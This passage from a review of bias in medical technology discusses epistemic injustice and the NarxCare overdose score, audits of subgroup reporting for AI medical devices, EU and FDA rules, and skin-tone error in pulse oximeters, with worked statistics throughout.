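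One common proposal lets patients set the values in such a system, for instance by ranking cancer treatments by quality of life instead of survival. Hardalupas objects that this treats patients as having preferences but not knowledge. An autistic person who rejects the official description of autism is disputing a factual claim. A right to appeal a single diagnosis wouldn't help much either, since the software would keep the same description.

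NarxCare offers some support for this view. Among the people in its original data who died, 7% had received medication for addiction. In data from 2017–2023, the figure was 23%. The company acknowledges that these drugs can distort the score, but in September 2023 the old model was still the generally available version, though some users had a newer one. The manual told clinicians to check the prescriptions themselves.

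The cost algorithm suggests that software can be easier to correct than doctors' views. When researchers changed its label to combine health with cost, the bias fell by 84%, and a company can send such a change to every hospital that uses its software. Changing the minds of thousands of doctors takes longer, as the Long COVID patients found without any AI being involved. Hardalupas doesn't compare software with textbooks and billing codes, so it remains open whether software makes categories harder to change than those already do.

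Herzog and Branford (2025), in *Relational Ethics and Structural Epistemic Injustice of AI in Medicine*, locate the problem in the relationships around the software. Decision-support tools carry shared knowledge between patients, medical staff and researchers. They argue that patients and staff risk losing their part in that exchange, including what they know about the patient's experience of everyday life, values, idea of good health and ways of living with a disease. This exclusion is structural and does not depend on anyone's ill will. Herzog's earlier *Inexplicable AI in Medicine as a Form of Epistemic Oppression* follows Dotson in holding that one kind of exclusion cannot be reduced to social or political oppression.

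Herzog and Branford want developers to include perspectives like that of the manual's patient with 17 prescribers from the start. The database has no place to record what in his life led him to see so many doctors. They also reject the idea that doctors will soon be obliged to use AI because it is the state of the art. But every test leaves out most of a patient's life, and in the case of a blood count this is no injustice. Their account needs a way to tell when an omission wrongs the patient.

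### Hummel's challenge

In *Privilege Under Review*, Hummel (2026) asks for evidence both that epistemic injustice is occurring and that it makes a system undesirable all things considered. He accepts that AI could plausibly spread such injustice, but objects that critics often go on to claim that it does.

Hummel's argument about the first point starts from Fricker's definition. If testimonial injustice requires prejudice, a critic has to show that prejudice caused the disbelief. Researchers have better evidence for automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A doctor who trusts the score over every patient may be making a serious mistake, but the mistake isn't a prejudice about anyone's identity. Other accounts of epistemic injustice have their own conditions, and Hummel thinks their defenders must show that these are met too.

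The patient must also have deserved more credibility than they got. In an example Hummel borrows from the philosopher Morten Byskov, airline passengers have a deep interest in a safe flight, but no one wrongs them by not asking them how to fly the plane. Carel and Kidd also accept that ill people are not always reliable. Medical AI exists largely to detect things that people miss, so if a tool is better than patients and doctors at some task, discounting their opinion on that task may simply be following the evidence. The question is therefore how accurate the tool is compared with the judgement it would replace. An unfounded charge of injustice may keep a useful tool out of clinics.

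On the second point, Hummel is responding to *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI* (Pozzi and Santoni de Sio, 2026), which argues that epistemic justice is important for enabling meaningful human control. Such control requires that a system responds to human reasons and that people can trace its results to human decisions. Hummel replies that human reasons also include preventing harm and doing good, and that justice does not automatically outweigh them. A hospital could decide, on balance, to keep a score that prevented many deaths but led doctors to doubt a few honest patients. Those patients would still have a complaint, and the hospital would need to show that the score had prevented those deaths.

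Hummel then separates two stages at which a system can do wrong. People first construct a medical problem by deciding what counts as a disease, which outcomes matter and what to aim for, and then they try to solve it. NarxCare could affect the first stage if doctors began to aim for fewer prescriptions instead of less pain and fewer deaths. Patients' experience may be indispensable at this stage, and Hummel asks whether people can still notice the shift and reverse it. He treats Hardalupas's worry as a question to investigate in each case. At the second stage, once people have agreed on the problem, he asks whether the tool is accurate and improves care.

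This division answers part of Pozzi's argument, but real disputes mix the stages. Even if a score predicted Kathryn's risk of overdose perfectly, her doctor would still have to decide whether that risk justified denying her all pain relief, which depends on what treatment is for. The score also wouldn't measure her pain. Kathryn doesn't need to be a good judge of overdose risk to know how much pain she is in or whom the pet medicines were for. Hummel reports David Coady's advice to separate the matters on which people are ignorant from those on which others wrongly disbelieve them.

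### How accurate the scores are

Hummel concludes that NarxCare commits an injustice because of its errors. He relies partly on *Validation and threshold identification of a prescription drug monitoring program* (Cochran, Brown and colleagues, 2021), which surveyed adults collecting opioids at 19 pharmacies and compared the Narx Score for opioids with a World Health Organization questionnaire about risky substance use. The pharmacies were in Ohio and Indiana, according to the study's protocol page, the CTN Library's *CTN-0093*.

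The score ranked an at-risk patient above a low-risk one about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Both the score and the questionnaire rated 37% of participants low-risk. The score flagged another 17.2% of participants whom the questionnaire rated low-risk, so about a third of its flags were false alarms. It failed to flag 13.4% of participants whom the questionnaire rated moderate- or high-risk. The people flagged wrongly were more likely to report disability, poor health and severe pain. The people the score missed were more likely to have overdosed before or to use other substances.

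Cochran and colleagues nevertheless recommended the score as a first screening tool, citing 86.5% accuracy. That figure appears to count the false alarms as successes, on the grounds that people in pain need help. Counting them this way is reasonable if a pharmacist responds to a flag by asking about pain, but a pharmacist who responds by refusing the prescription harms the person the flag was supposed to help. Bamboo Health publicised the study as validation of the score.

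The company's own later figures for the overdose score are worse. It tested the score on about 400 people who had died and 32,000 who had not, from a different state, in 2017–2023. The score flagged 63% of those who died and 59% of those who did not. The company reports a precision (the share of flagged people who died) of 52%, but that is what it would be if half of all patients died (63 ÷ (63 + 59) = 52%). With 400 deaths among 32,400 people, about 1.3% of the flags would be correct, compared with 1.2% if patients were picked at random.

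The odds of dying were over four times as high for people who scored 500 or more as for those who scored below 200, but the high scorers accounted for only 35 of the 400 deaths. The company's explanation is that illicit opioids, which pharmacies do not record, had become a much larger cause of death.

In the newest independent test, Wang and colleagues rebuilt the overdose model from the manual, using California's monitoring database and a large set of insurance claims. They also tried several more complex methods. The precision of their models ranged from 0.01 to 0.32, compared with the 0.75 that the company reported for its original data. They could not explain the difference, but suggested undisclosed inputs or flaws in how the company had built its sample as possible causes.

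Part of the gap may arise because the original precision of 0.75 assumes that half the patients die. The company's original sensitivity of 57% and specificity of 81% would give a precision of about 3% if 1% of patients had the outcome, and 27% if one in nine did. Those are roughly the outcome rates in the two datasets. The models also predicted addiction treatment and opioid-related diagnoses instead of overdose deaths, because neither dataset recorded those deaths as the company's did. The study is weak evidence that the company misreported its model, but it suggests that most alerts would be wrong in ordinary use.

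None of these studies measured whether patients are better off. McElfresh and colleagues found in 2023 that nobody had tested this for the overdose score, and that no public analysis broke its accuracy down by subgroup. They contrast it with STORM, a tool that the US veterans' health service developed on more than 1.1 million patients and evaluated with randomised designs. STORM scores the risk and recommends ways to reduce it. Its developers found that it predicts less well for older, non-white and female veterans. NarxCare could share this weakness without anyone knowing. The review of prescribing tools reports that building the monitoring databases into medical records makes doctors check them more and can reduce dangerous combinations of opioids and sedatives, but this doesn't show that the score adds anything to the list of prescriptions.

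### Where the challenge leaves the patient

Hummel considers the verdict on NarxCare "quite clear", but it is less secure by his own standard. The errors show that some patients deserved more credibility than the score gave them, but not that prejudice caused the disbelief. The verdict therefore needs a broader account of epistemic injustice, such as Anderson's institutional one. Judging relative accuracy also requires comparing the score with what doctors would have concluded without it, which Cochran and colleagues did not do. The company's later data are stronger evidence, because a flag barely better than chance gives a doctor almost no reason to doubt anyone.

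Hummel also concedes that demanding evidence can itself silence people. In fibromyalgia, pain persists although the established tests find nothing. If only those tests count as evidence, patients can never prove that doctors were wrong to disbelieve them. Researchers may also fail to look for an injustice because the people who suffer it have had no chance to describe it. Hummel sees no way to do without evidence, so he proposes widening what counts as evidence. The researchers in the pharmacy study did this in a modest way when they used patients' own questionnaire answers about their drug use as the standard for identifying the score's false alarms. Some patients may have understated their use, in which case the score was right more often than it seemed.

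## Audits of datasets and approved devices

In 2023, McElfresh and colleagues found no public figures on how well NarxCare's overdose score worked in any subgroup of patients. Such gaps are normal for medical software. Hospitals rarely see a product's training data, so they depend on the manufacturer's paperwork and on published tests. Several research teams have counted how often these documents describe the patients.

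### Published tests of radiology software

Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, collected 545 studies of 252 commercial AI products that read X-rays, CT scans and other medical images. They checked whether each study gave the number of patients by sex, age group, or race or ethnicity, and whether it reported the software's accuracy separately for each group.

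| Trait | Studies giving patient numbers | Studies giving both numbers and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 366 of 453 | 59 |
| Age group | 79 of 545 | 40 |
| Race or ethnicity | 45 of 545 | 8 |
| Any of these | 392 of 545 | 77 |

The total for sex is lower because 92 studies concerned organs such as the breast or prostate, where comparing the sexes makes little sense. Of the 45 studies that gave numbers for race or ethnicity, 12 acknowledged that most of their patients belonged to one group.

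In 307 studies, researchers knew how many men and women they had tested but did not publish how well the software performed for each sex. Cost is a poor excuse, because the studies were already paid for and the researchers probably only needed to sort their existing results by sex.

Walston and colleagues found no sign that subgroup results were becoming more common. The odds that a study included them rose by about 4% a year, but the data were consistent with anything from a 4% annual fall to a 13% rise. Studies became slightly more likely to report patient numbers. Sponsorship by the manufacturer made no detectable difference, but only 78 studies were sponsored this way, too few to rule out a large effect in either direction.

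AI studies in ophthalmology report race more often than those in radiology, but sex less often. *Multi-Year Analysis of Demographic Reporting in Ophthalmology Artificial Intelligence Studies* found that 35.8% of AI studies in highly cited ophthalmology journals between 2020 and 2023 reported race, ethnicity or ancestry, and 58.6% reported sex or gender. The corresponding figures in radiology were 8% and 81%, but the comparison is loose because the ophthalmology studies were not limited to commercial products.

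### What American authorisations disclose

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, publishes a summary of the evidence for each device it authorises. Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Showing equivalence does not always require a new study on patients.

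Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, read the summaries for all 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024. The summaries reported patients' sex for 73 devices and race or ethnicity for 26 (15.5%). An earlier review they cite found race or ethnicity reported for only 3.6% of 692 devices authorised up to 2023, so reporting has improved. But a doctor cannot tell from the share of test patients who were Black how often the device was wrong about them.

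*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) covered 903 devices listed by August 2024. Manufacturers reported a clinical performance study for 505 devices and stated that they had done none for 218. For the other 180, the summary did not make clear whether there had been a study. Only 145 of the 505 studies included information on sex subgroups, and 117 included information on age subgroups. Only 12 were randomised, and trials that measure patients' health are even rarer.

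Dementia software is worrying because doctors use it mostly on old people, whose brains vary a great deal. HMP Global Learning Network's *Limited Demographic Data Transparency Found in Evidence Supporting FDA-Authorized AI Devices* reports that Krista Chen of Johns Hopkins University and her colleagues searched FDA summaries and journal articles on 24 such devices, 20 of which measure the volume of parts of the brain. For 12 devices, they found nothing about the people in the training or validation data. Reporting was incomplete for 23 of the 24, and race or ethnicity was reported for at most two.

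Children are often missing from device labels as well as from the data. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* (Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) examined 952 submissions from 1995 to 2024 and found that the first device exclusively for children reached the market only in 2020. According to a summary of the study, Contemporary Pediatrics' *Pediatric AI devices remain rare, face longer FDA review* (2026), only 4.4% of the devices had a label for patients under 18, and 59.6% of the official statements of use did not mention age. A doctor considering a device whose statement omits age for a six-year-old cannot tell from the statement whether the manufacturer tested it on children. Almarie and colleagues found a paediatric use for a much higher share of the 2024 devices, 17.9%, but the two teams covered different years and may have counted devices for all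 ages differently.

The earlier review of 692 devices found information on income, education or living conditions for fewer than 1% of them. None of these teams counted disability, so there is no figure for it. Walston and colleagues chose sex, age and race or ethnicity because studies report them most often. That is a sensible way to design an audit, but the traits researchers neglect most can then drop out of the audits too.

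### How much an average can hide

Even if a study gives only the overall sensitivity, readers can calculate the worst result that any subgroup could have had. Suppose 100 people have a disease and the software catches 84 of them. If 47 of the 100 are women, the worst case for women is that all 16 missed patients were women. The software would then have caught every man but only 31 of the 47 women, or 66%.

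The same reasoning works for any group. The share of patients missed is 1 − S, where S is the overall sensitivity. If all of them belong to one subgroup, that subgroup's false negative rate is (1 − S) divided by x, its share of the patients with the disease. So:

minimum subgroup sensitivity = 1 − (1 − S) / x

Walston and colleagues took the overall sensitivity of 84% from 64 published results for Lunit Insight CXR, a program that reads chest X-rays. Women made up 47% of patients on average in those studies, and Asian patients made up 14% of the typical dataset. At that sensitivity, the software misses 16 of every 100 patients with disease. If 14 of the 100 are Asian, the 16 could include all of them, so the minimum sensitivity for Asian patients is zero. The software could miss everyone in a subgroup with share x whenever overall sensitivity is no higher than 1 − x, which is 86% here.

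| Overall sensitivity | Minimum if x = 0.47 | Minimum if x = 0.14 | Minimum if x = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| 90% | 79% | 29% | 0% |
| 95% | 89% | 64% | 0% |
| 99% | 98% | 93% | 80% |

Walston and colleagues calculate a subgroup's minimum possible sensitivity from its share of all patients tested, which is correct only if the disease is equally common in every group. If women were 47% of the people tested but 30% of those with the disease, the minimum for women would be 47%, not the 66% this method gives. The correct calculation requires the number of people with the disease in each group, which authors publish even less often than the number of patients.

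These minimums are worst cases, and real gaps are usually much smaller than they imply. For sensitivity to be zero in Asian patients, the software would have to detect about 98% of everyone else with the disease. In the invented blood test that used one threshold for two groups, overall sensitivity was about 95% and group B made up 5% of the sick. The minimum sensitivity for group B was therefore about 7%, while the true figure was 50%. But a hospital that knew only the overall sensitivity could not have told whether group B's was 7%, 50% or 100%.

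### Why small groups need large samples

Publishing results for a subgroup doesn't help much if it contains only a few sick people. If software catches nine out of ten, its measured sensitivity is 90%, but one more miss would make it 80%. For a sensitivity p measured on n people with the disease, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

To measure a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 points, n must therefore be about 139 people with the disease, because sensitivity is measured only in people who have it. Walston and colleagues get the same number from a related formula in their tuberculosis example, where 90% is close to the World Health Organization's target.

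One of the audited studies tested X-ray software at health facilities in Lesotho and South Africa, where about 10% of the patients had tuberculosis. At that rate, researchers need about 1,400 men and 1,400 women to find 139 cases in each sex. The study had 1,232 patients, about 123 of them with tuberculosis. If those cases were split evenly between the sexes, the margin of error for each sex would be between 7 and 8 percentage points.

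A study needs as many sick people from a small group as from a large one. For a group that makes up 14% of patients, that is still 139, and a study that recruits in proportion would have to enrol almost 10,000 patients to find them. Reporting separately on the women in that group, in line with Crenshaw's argument about overlapping groups, would take nearly 20,000.

By this standard, 14 of the 21 tuberculosis datasets were too small to compare men and women reliably. Total size was a poor guide to whether a dataset had enough cases. One dataset had 3,047 people but only about six cases (about 0.2%), while a slightly smaller one, with 2,812 people, easily had enough because 30% had tuberculosis.

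Even a study with 139 cases in each sex may miss a difference in how often the software catches cases in men and women. If it caught 90% of cases in men and 78% in women, a study of that size would have about an 80% chance of detecting the gap. It would usually miss a gap of 5 percentage points.

Authors can reasonably avoid drawing conclusions about small subgroups, but they should still report the numbers. If five studies each report how many of 30 sick women the software detected, other researchers can pool the results for all 150. Pooling works only if the studies tested similar versions of the software on similar patients, and there are too few studies. Even for CAD4TB, tuberculosis software with ten studies, Walston and colleagues found only six with enough patients of both sexes.

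### What the law asks for

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to legally requiring representative data. Article 10 covers the training, validation and testing data of high-risk AI systems, which include AI in many medical devices that require outside assessment. The data must be sufficiently representative of the people the system is meant for. Providers must also look for biases that could harm people's health or lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to correct them. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to include the system's performance for specific groups, where appropriate. This information goes to the hospitals that use the system and need not be public.

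Medical device manufacturers do not have to comply yet. The rules were due to apply to them from August 2027, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. The new date for AI in regulated products is 2 August 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). By October 2026, only one of the standards, on quality management, had been published.

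The duty may change before it applies. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where it will limit certain requirements, possibly including Article 10, for products whose own laws protect people at least as well. The EU is also rewriting its medical device rules. Trevino, in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*, dates the Commission's proposal to 16 December 2025, and Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reports that the European Parliament will vote on it in December 2026. In *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), the TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing organisations, warned that the reform could take medical devices out of the AI Act. Its members assess such devices, so they have an interest in keeping them under the Act.

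A dataset that mirrors the population exactly is "representative" in the ordinary sense, but it may include far fewer than 139 sick people from a small group. If regulators accept proportional data as sufficient, manufacturers could satisfy Article 10 without knowing how well their software works for that group.

One part of the 2026 amendment makes it easier to check for bias. European law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity and health, but the original Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias. The new Article 4a extends this permission to hospitals that use those systems and to other AI developers, though it does not require hospitals to check anything. Hospitals and developers may use sensitive data this way only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work, and they must delete it after correcting the bias.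 They also may not give other parties access to it, which seems to prevent outside researchers from repeating the check on the same data.

American rules are looser. In 2021, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published ten principles for good practice in machine learning, which include using representative data. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a draft guidance from January 2025, is more detailed and recommends testing performance in subgroups. It includes an example of a model card, a short description of a model and its performance that manufacturers could add to their public summaries. Guidance is not binding, and manufacturers are not supposed to implement a draft. The FDA put the final version on its "B-List" of guidance it will publish if resources allow. It has separately proposed testing pulse oximeters on people with a wider range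 of skin tones.

The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), explains how a manufacturer can get approval in advance for specified changes to its software. Such a plan could allow a company to retrain its model, without a new application, on data from a group it had missed. The plan does not by itself oblige the company to look for missing groups. Almarie and colleagues found plans for 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024.

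### What counting cannot settle

Software can work equally well for everyone even if its manufacturer has published nothing about subgroups. The manufacturer may also have tested subgroups without publishing the results, or shown the FDA more than appears in the public summary. A company that publishes a detailed breakdown of its patients may still sell software that fails some of them. The breakdown itself may also be wrong, since Ouyang and colleagues found errors in how medical records list race and ethnicity.

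The totals also depend on what the teams could find. Windecker and colleagues point out that Europe has no official public list of AI devices like the FDA's, so Walston and colleagues started from an independent register and a search of the medical literature. One author did the search, which may have missed studies. Their totals give widely used and rarely used programs equal weight, so the share of patients affected by untested software could be higher or lower than the share of studies suggests. Skin photographs pose a further problem because many collections do not record skin tone.

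These audits are better evidence of epistemic deprivation than of harm. A patient deciding whether to trust a scan result has an interest in knowing how often the software misses disease in people like her, whether or not it missed hers. The audits show that she usually cannot find out, but not why, because the researchers did not ask authors or manufacturers for their reasons. That matters because Newey and Rennick's definition depends on whether those reasons are good. Finding out whether the software fails her group requires running it on enough people like her and comparing its results with those of a more reliable test.

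## Pulse oximeters and wearables checked against reference measurements

Almost every hospital has a more reliable test than the pulse oximeter. A doctor or nurse draws blood from an artery, and a machine called a co-oximeter measures what share of the haemoglobin is carrying oxygen. Researchers can take an oximeter reading from the same patient at the same moment and subtract one figure from the other. Doctors rarely make this comparison in routine care, because drawing arterial blood is often painful. Putcha, Schichlein and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry*, cite an emergency department study in which only 1.1% of patients with chronic lung disease had the blood test. Doctors therefore have little chance of noticing when an oximeter is wrong.

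### From two colours of light to a percentage

Haemoglobin changes colour when it picks up oxygen. Without oxygen it absorbs much more red light, and with oxygen it absorbs somewhat more infrared. A pulse oximeter shines red light of about 660 nanometres and infrared light of about 940 nanometres through the finger, and a detector measures how much of each gets through.

Each heartbeat pushes fresh arterial blood into the fingertip, so for a moment the detector receives slightly less light. The size of that dip depends on how strongly the new blood absorbs the colour. Bone, fat and skin barely change between beats, so dividing the dip by the average light level removes most of their effect. The oximeter does this for both colours and then divides one result by the other:

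R = (ΔT_red / T_red) / (ΔT_infrared / T_infrared)

Here ΔT is the dip and T is the average. A simple formula turns R into the reading:

reading = C₁ − C₂ × R

If C₁ is 110 and C₂ is 25, an R of 0.6 gives a reading of 95%, and an R of 0.8 gives 90%.

To find the two constants, engineers use data from healthy volunteers, who breathe air with less and less oxygen until their saturation falls to about 70%. Researchers draw arterial blood as the saturation falls. Each sample pairs a true saturation with the R at that moment, and the engineers pick the constants that best fit the pairs. About 85% of the people in a typical calibration group have light skin, according to *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry* (Benner, Goel and Rea, 2026).

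Melanin, the pigment in skin, raises the reading because it blocks shorter wavelengths more than longer ones. If it blocked a third of the red light at every wavelength, the dip and the average would both shrink by a third and R would stay the same. But the light-emitting diodes give off a band of wavelengths, so the red light that gets through dark skin is shifted towards longer wavelengths, where blood with and without oxygen looks more alike. This lowers R and raises the reading. Melanin also sits in uneven clumps, so a slight movement of the clip changes how much of it the light crosses, which makes readings more erratic.

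Putcha and colleagues tested the optical effect of skin pigment on Hampshire pigs, which have patches of dark and pale skin. The same blood flows under both patches, so illness, age and hospital cannot explain any difference between them. Under pigmented skin, the red signal responded less to changes in oxygen. Although the study was in pigs, it makes it hard to argue that pigment is only a proxy for some other difference between patients.

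### Early warnings

*A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* recounts that researchers reported disagreements between oximeters and blood tests soon after the devices appeared in the 1980s. In 1990, Amal Jubran and Martin Tobin published a study of 54 patients on ventilators, 29 of them Black and 25 white. Aiming for a reading of 92% ensured enough oxygen in 91.7% of the white patients but in only 50% of the Black patients. Jubran and Tobin suspected that manufacturers had calibrated the devices mostly on white people, and recommended collecting data from Black patients. In *Pulse oximetry, racial bias and statistical bias* (2022), they knew of no manufacturer that had tried to adjust its formula in the 31 years since. Outsiders could not check because the formulas are trade secrets.

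The issue got wide attention only during the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2020, Sjoding and colleagues compared oximeter readings with blood tests from American hospitals. *The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case for doctors, reports their main result that when the oximeter showed 92–96%, true saturation was below 88% in 11.7% of Black patients and 3.6% of white patients. Doctors call this occult hypoxaemia, low oxygen that the oximeter fails to detect. *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children* found a smaller gap, 9.6% against 5.8%.

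These studies used existing records. The patients were not typical, because they had arterial blood drawn when a doctor was worried, and minutes could pass between the oximeter reading and the blood test. The records also listed race, which is a poor guide to skin tone. *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry* describes one study of COVID-19 patients in which, at a true saturation of 85–89%, oximeters read 5.8 points too high in Asian patients, 3.9 in Black patients and 2.4 in white patients. If melanin were the only cause, and race a good measure of it, Black patients should have had the largest error.

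Prospective studies also had weaknesses. *Effect of skin tone on the accuracy of the estimation*, a systematic review, judged 28 of 44 studies to be at high risk of bias. The two earliest volunteer studies it covers found no problem with readings on dark skin, but they only checked whether the readings correlated with blood results, and an oximeter that always read three points too high would still correlate perfectly.

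### The English study of 903 patients

Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, fixed most of these problems. Their EXAKT study tested five cheap fingertip oximeters that the National Health Service had lent to people with COVID-19 at home. The researchers recruited 903 adults on ventilators in 24 English intensive care units and deliberately oversampled people with dark skin.

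Staff placed two of the five models on fingers of the same hand, recorded the readings once they had settled, and immediately took an arterial sample that was already due. This produced 11,018 pairs of oximeter and arterial readings. The team measured skin tone on the back of the hand with a spectrophotometer, which records the colour of reflected light, and used the result to calculate an angle that is positive for light skin and negative for dark skin. They mainly compared a typical patient with light skin (46°) to a typical patient with dark skin (−44°).

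At the same true saturation, readings were 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher on dark skin, depending on the model. Even a difference this small can matter, because the health service had told patients at home to seek medical help if the reading was 94% or lower. Martin and colleagues counted how often the reading was above 94% when the true saturation was 92% or lower. This false negative rate was 7.6–62.2% for dark skin and 1.2–26.9% for light skin, depending on the model. Within a single model, it was 2.3 to 7.1 times as high for dark skin as for light skin.

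The choice of model also mattered so much that a patient with light skin and the worst oximeter was more likely to get false reassurance than a patient with dark skin and the best one. However, the models that missed the fewest cases tended to read low in general, so they gave more false alarms.

EXAKT also found that oximeters do not work worse on dark skin in every respect. All five models read too high when oxygen saturation was low and too low when it was high. At high saturations, the upward shift in readings on dark skin therefore offset part of the error, and patients with dark skin had fewer false alarms.

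The participants were much sicker than people monitoring themselves at home, and poor circulation in the fingers can make the skin-tone error larger, so the error may be smaller at home. Only 16% of the blood results were 92% or lower, and so few were below 88% that the estimates of occult hypoxaemia were imprecise. The study did not assess the more expensive oximeters that hospitals use.

Barros, Pinheiro and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy and Bias of Pulse Oximetry in the Intensive Care Unit*, tested three models on 100 patients in Brazil, also measured skin colour with an instrument, and found no evidence of a skin-tone effect. This is weak evidence against EXAKT, because only 10 patients were in the darkest category. For two of the models, the best estimate was that readings are about 2 points higher on very dark skin than on very light skin, with a margin of error running from about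 1 point lower to 5 points higher. That range includes everything EXAKT found.

### How one point becomes a large gap

A hypothetical oximeter shows how a small shift in readings can have such a large effect. Suppose its readings vary around their average with a standard deviation of 2 points. On light skin, it reads on average 1 point too high when oxygen is low and 1 point too low when oxygen is normal. On dark skin, its average reading is 1.5 points higher than on light skin at both oxygen levels. Every patient's true saturation is either 91%, which means they need help, or 97%, which means they don't, and a reading of 94% or lower prompts a call for help.

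| | Light skin | Dark skin |
|---|---|---|
| Average reading at a true 91% | 92% | 93.5% |
| Low oxygen missed | 16% | 40% |
| Average reading at a true 97% | 96% | 97.5% |
| False alarms | 16% | 4% |
| Overall error, if 16% of measurements are at 91% | 2.24 | 2.28 |

When true oxygen saturation is 91%, the average reading on light skin is one standard deviation below the cutoff, so only the highest readings are above it. On dark skin, the average is half a percentage point below the cutoff, and almost half the readings are above it. Many readings fall near the cutoff, so a small shift moves many of them across it.

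The last row gives the root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared error. Manufacturers report this figure and regulators check it, and it is almost identical for the two groups. Most measurements come from people with normal oxygen, where the shift on dark skin brings readings closer to the true value, and these smaller errors offset the larger errors at low oxygen in the average. Martin and colleagues also found no consistent relationship between overall error and skin tone in real devices.

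Benner and colleagues used average errors from an earlier analysis of published studies to calculate how likely a patient with a reading of 94% is to have a true saturation below 88%. The probability was 14% for Black patients and 7% for white patients. Readings for Black patients overestimated saturation by more on average (1.16 points against 0.44) and were more scattered (a standard deviation of 4.48 against 3.80). If white patients' readings had the same average error as Black patients' but kept their own scatter, the 7% would rise to about 10%. If they had the same scatter but kept their own average error, it would rise to about 11%. Subtracting a fixed amount from the readings would therefore remove only part of the gap.

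Recruiting more volunteers with dark skin would not remove it either, because a single formula has to compromise between groups, as the single threshold did in the invented blood test. Benner and colleagues point out that calibrating mainly on dark skin would give people with light skin more false alarms. *Equity-Driven Sensing System for Measuring Skin Tone–Calibrated Peripheral Blood Oxygen Saturation (OptoBeat)* describes a device that takes skin tone into account. Benner and colleagues would rather replace the lamps with lasers or other sources that emit a single wavelength, so that melanin could not shift the wavelength. They estimate that this would cut occult hypoxaemia by 83% in Black patients and 65% in white patients. They drew a straight line through two points, the average melanin content of African and European skin, and extended it to zero, so the exact percentages are not very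 reliable. A reduction in both groups is plausible, and it would mean that the present design also gives misleading readings for people with light skin.

### What regulators have asked for

The international standard for oximeters requires measurements from only ten people and sets no conditions on their skin tone. In 2013, the FDA recommended that American applications include at least two "darkly pigmented" subjects or 15% of the group, whichever was larger, so two were enough in a group of ten.

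Few manufacturers documented even that. Sleep Review reports that Kadija Ferryman of Johns Hopkins University and her colleagues searched 767 FDA summaries for 17 terms relating to race, ethnicity or skin colour. At least one term appeared in 4.1% of the summaries from before the recommendation and in 25% of those from 2016 to 2024. As in the audits of AI devices, a company may have done such tests without mentioning them in its summary. But many of the summaries that did use a term only called the volunteers "dark" or "light", so doctors could learn very little from them.

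The FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), a draft guidance, is much more demanding. It recommends:

- at least 150 healthy adults and 3,000 pairs of readings and blood results;
- at least a quarter of the volunteers in each of three skin-tone groups, and an instrument to measure skin colour where the sensor sits;
- a difference between skin tones of less than 1.5 points when the true saturation is above 85%, and less than 3.5 points at 70–85%.

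Martin and colleagues object that 1.5 points is at the upper end of what they found, and that differences this large went with large gaps in missed cases. The draft is a little stricter than this implies, because a manufacturer has to show with 95% confidence that the difference is below the limit, so a device whose true difference was exactly 1.5 points would almost always fail. But a device with a difference of 1 point could pass, and in the invented example it would miss 31% of low-oxygen cases on dark skin and 16% on light skin. A limit on missed cases would address the problem more directly but require many more measurements near the cutoff.

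The draft is not in force, and the 2013 recommendation stands until the FDA publishes a final version. The agency's plans for fiscal 2026 listed the oximeter guidance as still in development. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the plans for fiscal 2027 make the final version a second-tier priority. According to MedTech Dive, the draft recommends that manufacturers of oximeters already on sale test them for equal performance and send in the results, and the FDA plans to list the devices that pass, but both steps depend on companies volunteering.

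This history bears on whether the gap is epistemic deprivation, which requires that people lack valuable knowledge for no good reason. In the 1980s, manufacturers could perhaps say they had no reason to expect a difference. After 1990 they had a published warning and a specific suggestion, and the tests needed a few dozen volunteers. Cost is a weak excuse for not testing a device that hospitals use on nearly everyone. Prejudice need not have played any part. Tobin and Jubran even want statisticians to stop calling the average error "bias", because the word suggests that objects can be prejudiced.

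### Age, body size and other sensors

Researchers have studied skin tone more than any other trait, but other traits may also matter. Barros and colleagues found that readings were too high by a further 0.05 to 0.06 percentage points for each year of a patient's age, after adjusting for skin colour and true saturation. Between a patient of 50 and one of 80, that adds up to 1.5–1.8 points, as much as the largest skin-tone difference in EXAKT. The study covered 100 patients in one hospital and cannot explain the result, but age may be a proxy for poorer circulation or more severe illness.

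Testing under the FDA's draft would be unlikely to reveal such an effect. Manufacturers would describe the volunteers' age, sex and body mass index, but the limits on differences between groups apply only to skin tone. Volunteers must also be healthy enough to have their oxygen lowered to 70%, which tends to rule out frail old people. The draft also recommends excluding anyone with uneven skin tone where the sensor sits, such as people with vitiligo on their hands. For children under 12, manufacturers would test the child-sized sensor on adults and add some blood samples from children.

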